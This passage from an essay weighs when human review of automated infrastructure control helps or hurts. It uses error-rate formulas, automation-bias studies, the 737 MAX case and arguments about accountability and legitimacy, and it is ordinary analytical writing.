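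A good setting can also become unsafe as conditions on the grid change. A threshold that is safe on a winter evening, when many large generators are running, may be unsafe on a sunny spring morning, when few are. Albustami and Taha propose a program to detect this. For each possible event, such as the loss of a power plant, it estimates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the few seconds in which the relay would act, and predicts which relays would trip in turn. If fast-acting equipment could stop the chain of trips, the program also finds the cheapest way to use it. In tests on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within those few seconds. No control room has yet shown that it works on live data, which are less complete than simulated data. But it offers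 people a realistic role, because it would warn them while they still have minutes or hours to change the settings or add safety margin.

Finally, people need the authority to act in the time they have. The Spanish grid operators in recordings that Endesa supplied to EPRI saw the problem while it was building. They discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling power stations in the south, and mentioned the market's merit order, which ranks power stations by price, as an obstacle to bringing in more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to override it. The power companies' association still blames Red Eléctrica for how it ran the grid on the day of the blackout, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), and Red Eléctrica denies any failure.

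## Whether a human check improves the result

Even with enough time and clear authority, a person who checks a controller's actions can make the results worse, because anyone who can stop a wrong action will sometimes stop a right one. Out of 1,000 blackout plans, 950 are sound and 50 are faulty. The operator who had time to review them refuses about 48 of the sound plans and approves 10 of the faulty ones. That is about 58 mistakes, compared with 50 if the operator had approved everything. The review does raise the share of sound plans among the approved ones to about 99 per cent, but that figure leaves out the sound plans the operator refused.

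### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the controller is wrong with probability p. The reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d (the c of the earlier formula) and spoils a right one with probability f. After the check, the share of actions that end up wrong is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

This is smaller than p only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

The left side is the errors that the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors that the reviewer adds. For a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of wrong actions and spoils 1 per cent of right ones, the results are:

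| Controller's errors | Errors after the check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.90% |
| 5% | 2.95% |
| 1.64% | 1.64% |
| 1% | 1.39% |
| 0.1% | 1.04% |

When the controller gets 5 per cent of its actions wrong, the human check cuts errors by two-fifths. At 1 per cent, the same reviewer adds more errors than they remove, because there are fewer wrong actions to catch and more right ones to spoil. The break-even error rate is f / (d + f), where d is the share of wrong actions the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right actions they spoil. Here it is about 1.6 per cent. However good the controller becomes, about 1 per cent of outcomes will still be wrong if this reviewer handles every action, because they spoil about 1 per cent of right actions. Catching more faults would not help much either. If the controller errs once in a thousand actions, even a reviewer who catches every fault reduces errors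 only if they spoil fewer than one right action in a thousand.

Whether a human check helps depends on the error rate among the actions the reviewer sees, which a designer can change. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong actions but spoils 1 per cent of right ones. If a program sends the reviewer only 50 doubtful actions, including 6 of the 10 wrong ones, the reviewer catches 3.6 wrong actions on average and spoils 0.44 right ones. This lowers the overall error rate from 1 per cent to 0.68 per cent, whereas checking all 1,000 would raise it to 1.39 per cent.

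The condition also depends on a right action replacing the wrong one once somebody catches it. On a grid this often doesn't happen, because rejecting a bad remedy for an overloaded line leaves the line overloaded. A catch should count towards d only if a better response follows in time.

### Unequal mistakes and the cost of waiting

Counting errors treats a faulty plan that goes through and a sound plan that someone refuses as equally bad, and they seldom are. Let A be the cost of carrying out a wrong action, B the cost of spoiling a right one, and D the average cost of making every action wait for the check. The check is then worthwhile if

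p × d × A > (1 − p) × f × B + D

Suppose a program proposes plans to restore power to 10,000 customers, and 1 per cent of the plans are faulty. Carrying out a faulty plan trips the network again and adds 100,000 customer-hours of outage. Wrongly refusing a sound plan prolongs the outage by an hour, which adds 10,000 customer-hours. With the same reviewer as before, the check prevents an average of 600 customer-hours of outage per plan by catching faults and adds 99 through wrongful refusals. The net saving is 501 customer-hours per plan, even though the check increases the total number of errors.

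But every customer waits during the review, so the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about three minutes. A two-minute check adds 333 customer-hours of waiting, and a four-minute check adds 667. If a faulty plan could electrify a line that a crew is repairing, A is so large that even a slow and mediocre check is worthwhile. The Waymo case at dark traffic lights was close to the opposite, since most of the harm came from waiting.

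### Bainbridge's ironies

So far d has been a fixed property of the reviewer, but in practice it probably falls as the controller improves, for reasons that Bainbridge (1983) set out for process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left mostly to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs, and people are poor at both.

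People who monitor automated systems have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments going back to 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but it is unclear who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

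A working controller can also hide a fault. If the town's water tank springs a leak of 5 litres a second, the simple rule opens the valve a little further and the level settles only five centimetres lower. If engineers have added the second term, which removes lasting errors, the level returns to exactly three metres. The tank looks normal to the operator until the leak exceeds what the valve can supply.

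Taking over is hard because it takes practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. An operator who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again, and has to take over when the plant is behaving oddly, without a feel for its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without this knowledge or use some of the available time to catch up.

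Bainbridge's last and more fundamental difficulty is that if engineers installed a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and on observations of plants, so it gives no values for d. Bainbridge also predicted that the problem would get worse with time. In 1983 many operators of automated plants had once run them by hand, but most of those operators have since retired, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would lack those manual skills.

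Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made it fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much control people had kept before the failure made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. Their remedy would be to leave some decisions to people, which is slower while the automation is working.

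### Eighty students and an aid that erred

The most useful figures come from an old experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

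Students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking its recommendations or looking for what it has missed. Excessive trust does not obviously explain the result, because the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was actually 94 per cent for both announcements and instructions.

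*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made what appears to be the same experiment famous. Its abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it. Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the gap should alarm designers of modern cockpits. That concern is fair for the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the NASA report gives 88.67 correct responses for the aided students and 83.68 for the others, so the aid helped on balance.

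The more interesting comparison for an infrastructure operator is between the students using the aid and the aid alone. The experiment did not test the aid alone, but we can work out the result from its design. The aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right if it had been wired directly to the buttons. The students corrected 5.64 of its 12 errors but got 4.97 of the other 88 events wrong, for a net gain of two-thirds of an event. In the check condition, p was therefore 12 per cent, d was 47 per cent and f was 5.6 per cent, which only just satisfies it. If the aid had made half as many errors and the students had behaved the same way, their involvement would have made the results worse.

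Some of the 4.97 lost events were probably ones the students missed while busy with the joystick. The simulator took no action until someone pressed a button, so inattention blocked right actions as well as letting wrong ones through. If the aid had acted unless the student objected, those lapses would have done no harm. A person in the loop can therefore have a higher f than the same person on the loop, purely because a lack of response stops the action in the first case and allows it in the second.

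Adding a second person did not help in a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. A designer who expects a second reviewer to catch 60 per cent of what the first missed, and so multiplies their miss rates, is assuming that the two reviewers' errors are independent, which these crews did not show.

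### People and AI together

Skitka's students and their aid together did about as well as the aid alone, which is slightly better than usual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

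That average conceals two very different situations. Where the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that other researchers ran with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. For two of them the accuracy was:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
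|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The paper's hypothesis is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it do so in the wrong places. The person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the finding applies directly to human approval.

These figures don't transfer directly to a control room. The AI in the table was wrong more than a quarter of the time, and no utility would let such an inaccurate controller operate a breaker. Human review is less likely to improve the results of a much more accurate controller. However, the experiments' scoring treats harmless errors and disasters alike, while the case for human approval rests largely on preventing disasters.

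The newer evidence looks much the same. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 this had produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with hardly any overlap with the earlier set. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, although the second figure is based on only 171 comparisons. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong, but the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to reverse the pattern.

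In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI gave explanations made no measurable difference, but in the newer experiments explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Results were also better when people and AI did separate parts of the task, a division that only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed in advance. These associations come from very different studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas for further experiments.

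### Professionals at their own work

Much of this research used students or paid online participants, who, unlike people who run a power station, have little reason to care whether a recommendation is wrong. A literature review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), suggests that this difference matters. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Where experts did show the bias on such tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Participants' effort and knowledge may therefore account for a good part of the effect.

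The way a check is set up also matters. In one experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the public first identified an object themselves and then received advice, some of it wrong. Both groups switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate below 10 per cent. Skitka's students, who did not commit to an answer first, followed about two in three wrong instructions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but committing to an answer beforehand plausibly explains part of the gap. Checks seem to work less well when correcting the AI takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of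 AI. A control-room screen where approval takes one click and refusal requires a written reason would presumably lower d in the same way.

Researchers still disagree about whether professionals suffer as much as students when automation fails. The prevailing view is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall further: automating more of a job improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. This view is based on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the degree of automation in each experiment and correlated it with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over after a complete failure. In six experiments that compared automation that only analyses a situation with automation that also selects the action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. If this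 holds up, the riskiest step in automating a control room is going from showing operators what is wrong to telling them what to do.

All but four of the 18 studies used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that they found none. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the experiment showed no effect but deny that it properly tested their claim. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also used experts in a realistic simulation, with three levels of automation, and confirmed some of the laboratory results. The gain in routine work is well supported, but the size of the loss among trained staff when automation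 fails remains uncertain, and −0.90 is a poor estimate of it.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used an air traffic control simulator to examine what happens when controllers have a simple aid alongside a more advanced one. The simple aid could help them when the advanced one failed, as long as the simple aid remained reliable. If it failed too, having both could be worse. The tank's second gauge likewise helps only as long as it is reliable.

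Remote supervision of vehicles is one of the few areas where researchers have studied f directly. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by the remote operators of an automated vehicle. In a broader review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) found the same human limitations recurring across studies of remote driving, monitoring and assistance. They urge the industry to ask under what conditions anyone should use remote operation, instead of whether it is possible.

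### Four seconds in the cockpit

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a safety case depends on a value of d that nobody has measured. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pitched too steeply into the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor was wrong, it would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and could do so again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

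Boeing's safety assessment relied on the crew to handle this. Pilots had already memorised a drill for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which ends with using two switches to cut power to its motor. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and begin to counter it within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. Before the first crash, it had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A congressional committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

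The simulator tests behind the assessment were also too easy. According to US accident investigators, Boeing reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real failures, the faulty sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to identify one fault while several alarms were active and the aircraft was close to the ground.

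Three Boeing 737 MAX crews had to respond when MCAS, an automated flight-control system, wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The first, on a Lion Air flight the evening before the first crash, had an additional pilot in the cockpit. They used the cut-off switches to stop the motor that moves the stabiliser, and reached their destination. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, corrected the nose-down movement more than twenty times, and crashed into the Java Sea. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in March 2019 knew about MCAS from the first accident and used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off.

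Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list the case among failures of data quality, which is reasonable because MCAS relied on a single sensor. But a bad reading was foreseeable, and Boeing accepted the risk because it expected pilots to deal with the consequences. Three crews are too few to estimate d, but one success among them is hard to reconcile with a design that needed nearly every crew to succeed. A correct diagnosis also helps little if it comes too late, as the third crew's did. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event, and regulators required simulator training for pilots. The changes to MCAS reduced the number of wrong actions, and the training was meant to help crews catch the rest.

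### Oversight as false assurance

Boeing's assessors stated their assumption as a number, which rules requiring human oversight often fail to do. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and give agencies and vendors someone to blame when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show that the algorithm is appropriate in the first place and that the proposed oversight works.

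The first step is a little too strong for control rooms. Green was writing about decisions on people, such as whom to release from jail before trial, where it may take years to learn whether the reviewer was right, if anyone ever does. A grid operator who wrongly rejects a switching plan often finds out within minutes. People learn when to overrule a machine from this kind of feedback, so d may well be higher in control rooms. The second step does not depend on how good people are, because a rule that requires only a person's approval treats a reviewer who catches nine faults in ten the same as one who catches none.

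Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that overseeing an AI agent can wear people out. Users have to pursue their own task, approve the agent's steps and anticipate the consequences, while the agent produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them. This leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals can then become part of the human feedback that developers use to train models.

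This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, and the new evidence for it comes mostly from programmers and chatbot users. Experienced developers, for example, trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents do not yet operate valves and breakers on any scale, so the claim is still a forecast for infrastructure. The forecast seems reasonable for engineers who use agents to draft switching plans or rewrite controller settings, because that work closely resembles programming.

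The reply to all of these critics is that d and f depend on the arrangement, and better design and training can improve them. Mitchell and colleagues agree, and their proposals include deliberate pauses, staff rotation and practice to maintain skills. Some evidence suggests that such measures work. A visual alert made remote vehicle operators less likely to intervene needlessly. In the experiment with two-person crews, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions. However, the training did not help with events that the aid failed to announce. Those errors matter most for a supervisor whose main job is to notice what the controller has missed. Some claims about design also lack supporting measurements. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) credits the GridOptions tool with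 reducing both excessive and insufficient reliance, but reports no error rates with and without it.

The reply succeeds for a particular control room only if d and f can improve as fast as the controller does, which is hard to find out from normal operation. If a program makes 100 proposals a day and one in a thousand is wrong, the operators see a wrong one about every ten days. Collecting 30 wrong proposals would take most of a year, and someone would have to establish afterwards which proposals were wrong. A simulator can present 30 faults in a week, but it will give a usable figure only if it is realistic and includes the false alarms and conflicting readings that Boeing's tests left out.

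## Responsibility and the right to decide

Suppose a grid controller must cut off one of two districts within two seconds, with no time to ask anyone, or the whole city will lose power. Both districts have 8,000 homes and draw the same amount of power, so cutting off either would save the grid. The north has tower blocks where 3,000 older residents depend on lifts, and the south has a cold store that would lose €90,000 of food. The controller cuts off the north in time, and the rest of the city keeps its power.

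In engineering terms, the controller made no mistake: it acted within its time limit, and a reviewer would have had nothing to correct. Residents of the north might still ask why they lost power and the south did not, who decided that, and by what right. Such questions lead to arguments for human involvement that do not depend on how often the machine errs. The main ones concern accountability, legitimacy and novelty.

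### Someone has to answer for the harm

The accountability argument runs as follows:

1. When a control decision harms people, someone owes them an answer, which means an explanation and sometimes an apology, compensation or punishment.
2. A machine cannot give that answer.
3. It is unfair to demand an answer from a person who had no control over what happened.
4. Therefore, some person must have had control over the decision.

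Current law supports the claim that machines cannot bear responsibility. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems with dogs, which can also injure people but which the law treats as objects that cannot bear responsibility. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a discount was available after the trip. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more open to holding accountable either an AI system itself or an associated entity, such as its owner. The owner of a grid controller is easy to find, so there is little reason to hold the controller accountable instead.

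*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents have done, lists four gaps in responsibility that philosophers distinguish. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain what happened, no public body that accounts for it to citizens, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent it. Good records help with blame and public explanation, but they do not make anyone take preventive steps, such as checking relay settings before an emergency.

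Most doubts about the argument concern control. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits the philosopher Andreas Matthias with introducing the idea of a "responsibility gap". He argued that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so nobody can be responsible for the results. If he is right, the argument requires a responsible person who does not exist. In practice, an organisation can always find someone to hold responsible by requiring an operator to approve or supervise the machine. The greater danger is that this person will have to answer for results they could not control.

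### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to operators who had little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the cooling water, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened and stuck. Backup water could not get through because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling-water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps,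 and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. "Human error" could also describe the mistakes of the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored a troublesome filter, but Elish points out that in such reports the term usually means the operator's error.

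Certification can make this outcome more likely. Elish describes American rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people handle sudden handovers badly. A failed handover can then be attributed only to the pilot. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX relied on a similar handover.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed. Sometimes the blame is not misplaced, as when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and the blame fell on its software. Investigators had already traced the fault by the time those accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. The technicians' screens had also indicated that no dose had been delivered.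 The risk of blaming the wrong person seems highest when an accident makes the news at once and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

In the two-district case, a utility could create a moral crumple zone by giving an operator an approval button. Nobody can weigh up two districts in two seconds, but the log would contain the operator's name. The utility would have a human in the loop, and the operator would have to answer for a decision they had no control over.

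### Tracking and tracing

In the debate on autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners endorsed "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the best-known account of what control requires, proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs, but it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

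Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can understand what the system is capable of and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

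Neither condition requires a person to act at the time. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, but they also doubt that following an official procedure before deployment is enough if the commander does not understand the weapon. They compare the commander's position with that of pilots, who normally defer to collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies. Pilots are responsible for checking beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and the designers must make that check possible.

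Control exercised in advance also offers a reply to Matthias. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who deploy an AI agent can take precautions against a type of harm even if they cannot foresee the particular incident. Because they can, they are answerable for the harm, whether or not they were at fault. They owe an explanation, and are open to blame only if it neither justifies nor excuses their decision. Several parties can each owe a full explanation, so a utility cannot avoid giving its own by pointing to its supplier.

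This seems fair to both sides. Residents of the north are entitled to an explanation, and nobody has to pretend that a manager controlled those two seconds. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person supervising AI agents, and leave out cases where an institution is responsible, as is nearly always true for a grid.

### Choosing who goes without

The legitimacy argument concerns the choice between the districts:

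1. When there is not enough power for everyone, any way of choosing who loses it puts some people's interests ahead of others'.
2. Measurements alone cannot settle whose interests should come first, and reasonable people disagree about it.
3. If people cannot opt out of such a choice, only someone whose authority they can recognise and challenge has the right to impose it on them.
4. Technical skill does not confer that authority, whether a machine or an engineer has it.
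5. Therefore, a legitimate decision-maker has to make the choice.

Even if the utility programs the controller to do the least total harm, someone must put a price on losing the use of a lift, and no measurement of the grid can show which price is right. If everything else is equal, a price below €30 per resident makes the 3,000 residents' loss smaller than the cold store's €90,000, so the controller cuts off the north. Above €30, it cuts off the south.

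The same kind of choice arises on railways. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a highly automated design in which software reschedules trains by itself and supervisors adjust the criteria for which trains get priority. The supervisors don't approve individual changes, but by adjusting the criteria they decide whose delays matter more.

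A harder objection to answer is that the person in the control room has no special role under this argument. An operator who prefers to spare the south has no more mandate than a relay does, and is less predictable. Defenders of the argument should concede this. They are arguing that a regulator, council or other publicly accountable body should make the decision, which is no reason for an operator to approve each cut.

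However, collective decisions can make accountability harder. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Braham and van Hees about procedures in which group members judge the options on several criteria. Any such procedure that always leaves someone responsible for the outcome and avoids what they call fragmentation of responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the result. The theorem covers only procedures of that type, but it gives reason not to expect a vote to produce one clearly responsible individual. As a practical compromise, the council could vote on the rule, and a named official could explain it and report on its use.

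### When the goal itself is wrong

The novelty argument applies to situations that nobody prepared for:

1. Engineers write rules for situations they can imagine, and models learn from situations that have occurred or that someone has simulated.
2. Some infrastructure crises fall outside both.
3. In such a crisis, the controller's goal may be wrong as well as its method.
4. Only people with the proper authority may change the goal.
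5. Therefore, people must be able to step in.

A chemical spill might contaminate the river that supplies a town's water tank. The level controller would keep the tank filled to three metres with contaminated water, and a better forecast of demand would not help. Someone has to decide to abandon the goal of a full tank and instead keep the water from reaching people's homes.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Because circumstances change, this includes replacing goals that no longer serve their purpose. They also recommend always asking who is in control and at what level. During the spill, the controller achieves its operational goal, a level of three metres, while the water company fails at the higher goal of supplying safe water.

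People may be no better than machines in a crisis, though. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that humans are better at interpreting unfamiliar situations and redefining the problem, but they acknowledge that stress and information overload narrow people's attention and cause more misjudgements. The operators at Three Mile Island were in an unfamiliar situation when they switched off the pumps that the reactor needed. Future models may also understand such situations better than a tired operator.

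This objection defeats the argument only where it relies on people handling unfamiliar problems better than machines. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may change. People's authority to change the goal does not depend on the answer. Li and colleagues similarly say that organisations can automate routine checks and execution, but that people or institutions have to authorise and revise the purposes.

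Even noticing that the goal is wrong may take information from outside the system, just as the tank's operator needed a second gauge to notice the stuck sensor in time. Li and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell two situations apart if it reads only records that are identical in both. The tank's level record, for example, is the same whether the water is clean or contaminated. A chemical sensor could detect the contamination without a person, and the company could program the inlet to close when the sensor raises an alarm. But the company would then have imagined the situation and decided in advance what matters more. The novelty argument, like the legitimacy argument, therefore rests mainly on the idea that some decisions belong to people, however well a machine might make them, and less on human ingenuity than it first appears.

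### Three ways to choose the north

The controller in the two-district case could have come to cut power to the north in several ways. The regulator might have adopted a rule after public hearings that the districts take turns, and it was the north's turn. An engineer might have put the north's feeder first on the relay's list years ago because its breaker was the easiest to connect. Or a model trained to minimise the compensation the utility pays might have learned to keep the cold store running. The same people lose power at the same moment in all three cases, so the cases differ in who made the choice and why.

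With the public rule, the system tracks the regulator's reasons, because a different rule or a different history of cuts would have led to a different choice. The decision also traces back to officials who knew what the rule would do and that they would have to defend it. The rule therefore satisfies the accountability and legitimacy arguments, provided that residents had a real chance to challenge it. Whether it shares outages fairly is a separate question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue wrong goals, so a regulator could be fully in control of a rule that always cuts off the poorer district.

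The rule also works badly when circumstances change. If a dialysis clinic opened in the north last month, a simple rotation would not reflect it, and the regulator would owe the patients an explanation. The regulator may have an excuse if nobody could have told it about the clinic in time, but hardly if it never asked for updates.

The engineer's default fails on both accountability and legitimacy. The order in which the relay cuts power was based on ease of connection, which has no bearing on who should go without it. The engineer knew how the relay worked but regarded the order of the list as a wiring matter, while the managers answered for the utility's policies without knowing that the list contained one. This is the same gap as between the programmers and the commanders. It could be fixed without changing the relay. If the regulator examined the list, held hearings and adopted it unchanged,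 the north would still lose power first, but someone with the authority to choose would have done so knowingly, and residents would know whom to challenge.

The learned policy is the hardest to judge because its reasons are not written down. It may respond to compensation payments in the way the image classifier responded to snow. Engineers can test this in a simulator by increasing the number of residents who depend on lifts while leaving the payments unchanged. If the model's choice never changes, the model is not tracking hardship. A regulator could publish the model's choices in thousands of simulated emergencies and adopt the policy on that basis, which would do much to make it legitimate. However, the approval would cover only the tested version, so a utility that retrained the model every month would soon be running a policy the regulator had not adopted.

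In an unfamiliar emergency, the learned policy might still do better than the rotation. With the right data, it could take account of a failed backup generator at a hospital, but only if someone had already decided that such a failure matters more than compensation.

### Authority over the rule

When an emergency leaves only two seconds to respond, people have to decide in advance what rule the system will follow, instead of approving its action at the time. This is no less legitimate, since the operator never had a mandate to choose between the districts. It also improves accountability, because the people who set the rule had months to understand its effects and the operator would have had seconds.

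The rule for choosing between the districts has to exist before an emergency. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. If public hearings take six months, the last time to decide on the rule is six months before the emergency, and nobody knows when that will be.

People need to keep reviewing a rule after they adopt it. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which people specify the purposes, the limits and the conditions for handing a decision back to a person, then inspect what the system did and revise their instructions. They emphasise inspecting patterns as well as single actions. For example, every cut could follow the rotation correctly while the north's turns kept falling on winter evenings, and people reviewing one cut at a time would not notice.

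The novelty argument still requires that people be able to intervene during the outage. The two-second limit applies only to opening the breaker, and the north may then be without power for hours. In that time, operators can learn about the dialysis clinic, reconnect the north and disconnect the south instead, if the rule allows them to depart from the rotation. A rule that fixed the whole outage in advance would exclude human judgement even when there was time to use it.

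An organisation can also have formal authority over a rule without being able to use it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented rules and regular reviews can create an illusion of control, and that people affected by a decision need recognised standing and resources to contest it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to maintain essential services afterwards. If suspending the load-shedding controller would leave the city unprotected, the regulator needs a simpler relay scheme ready to take over before it can change the rule in practice.

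## Which control decisions suit automation

For each kind of control decision, a utility must choose whether a device acts alone, a person watches it, or a person approves the action first. The choice depends mainly on six properties: how quickly the action is needed, whether it can be reversed, how bad the worst outcome is, how well tests cover the situation, whether a wrong action would be detected, and whether a tested fallback exists. Engineers can gather evidence on each property and can often change it by changing the design.

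### Establishing the six properties

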